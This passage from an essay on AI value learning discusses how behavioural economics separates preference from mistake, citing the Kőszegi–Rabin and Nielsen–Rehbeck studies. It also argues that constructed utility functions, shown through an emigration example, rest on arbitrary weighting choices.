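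Someone who wanted to treat her as rational could say that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that the theory that she is mistaken is better because it makes general predictions in advance, whereas the alternative has to be fitted to each result afterwards. Their method identifies a mistake by relying on a preference known in one setting, as Shah and colleagues did when they learned a planner from known rewards. The assumption about money is easy to accept, but it is harder to find an equally obvious preference that would reveal people's mistakes in choosing a career.

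This approach can also treat some apparent changes in preference as mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a 2002 study in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. They offered significantly less if they had recently had a dose than if they were craving one, although the future situation was the same in both cases. A plausible explanation is that even experienced addicts underestimate a craving they don't currently feel.

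People may also recognise their own inconsistency as a mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants an incentive to report which standard rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit, which suggests that they did not regard every choice as expressing what they wanted. But they may have constructed consistent preferences during the experiment, and a rule that two choices must agree does not determine which one to change.

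### A constructed utility function

A utility function may be useful even if it didn't exist until someone constructed it. A commenter on Armstrong's post compares reward functions to an Earth-centred model of the solar system, which can fit any observations if astronomers add enough circles to the planets' orbits. Similarly, a reward function can describe anything, and the best one depends on its intended use. Armstrong's plan to combine partial preferences would also construct a utility function rather than discover one.

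A constructed utility function may be enough for prediction and for bounded tasks. A route planner can use a fixed exchange rate between travel time and road tolls, and a driver who dislikes the result can change it. If a system uses a constructed function to run someone's life, however, low regret shows only that the system optimises the function well. Its builders also need to check whether the person would accept the results and how much those results depend on arbitrary choices made in constructing the function.

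For the possible emigrant, they depend almost completely on such choices. Suppose staying scores 10 for political freedom and 0 for material security, and leaving scores the reverse. A builder who gives freedom a weight of 0.51 and security 0.49 will have the person stay, by 5.1 to 4.9, and one who reverses the weights will have them leave. Neither builder has misread the person, because the person has no exact weights. A more cautious system could point out the conflict, but it would then be leaving one of the most important decisions of the person's life to them.
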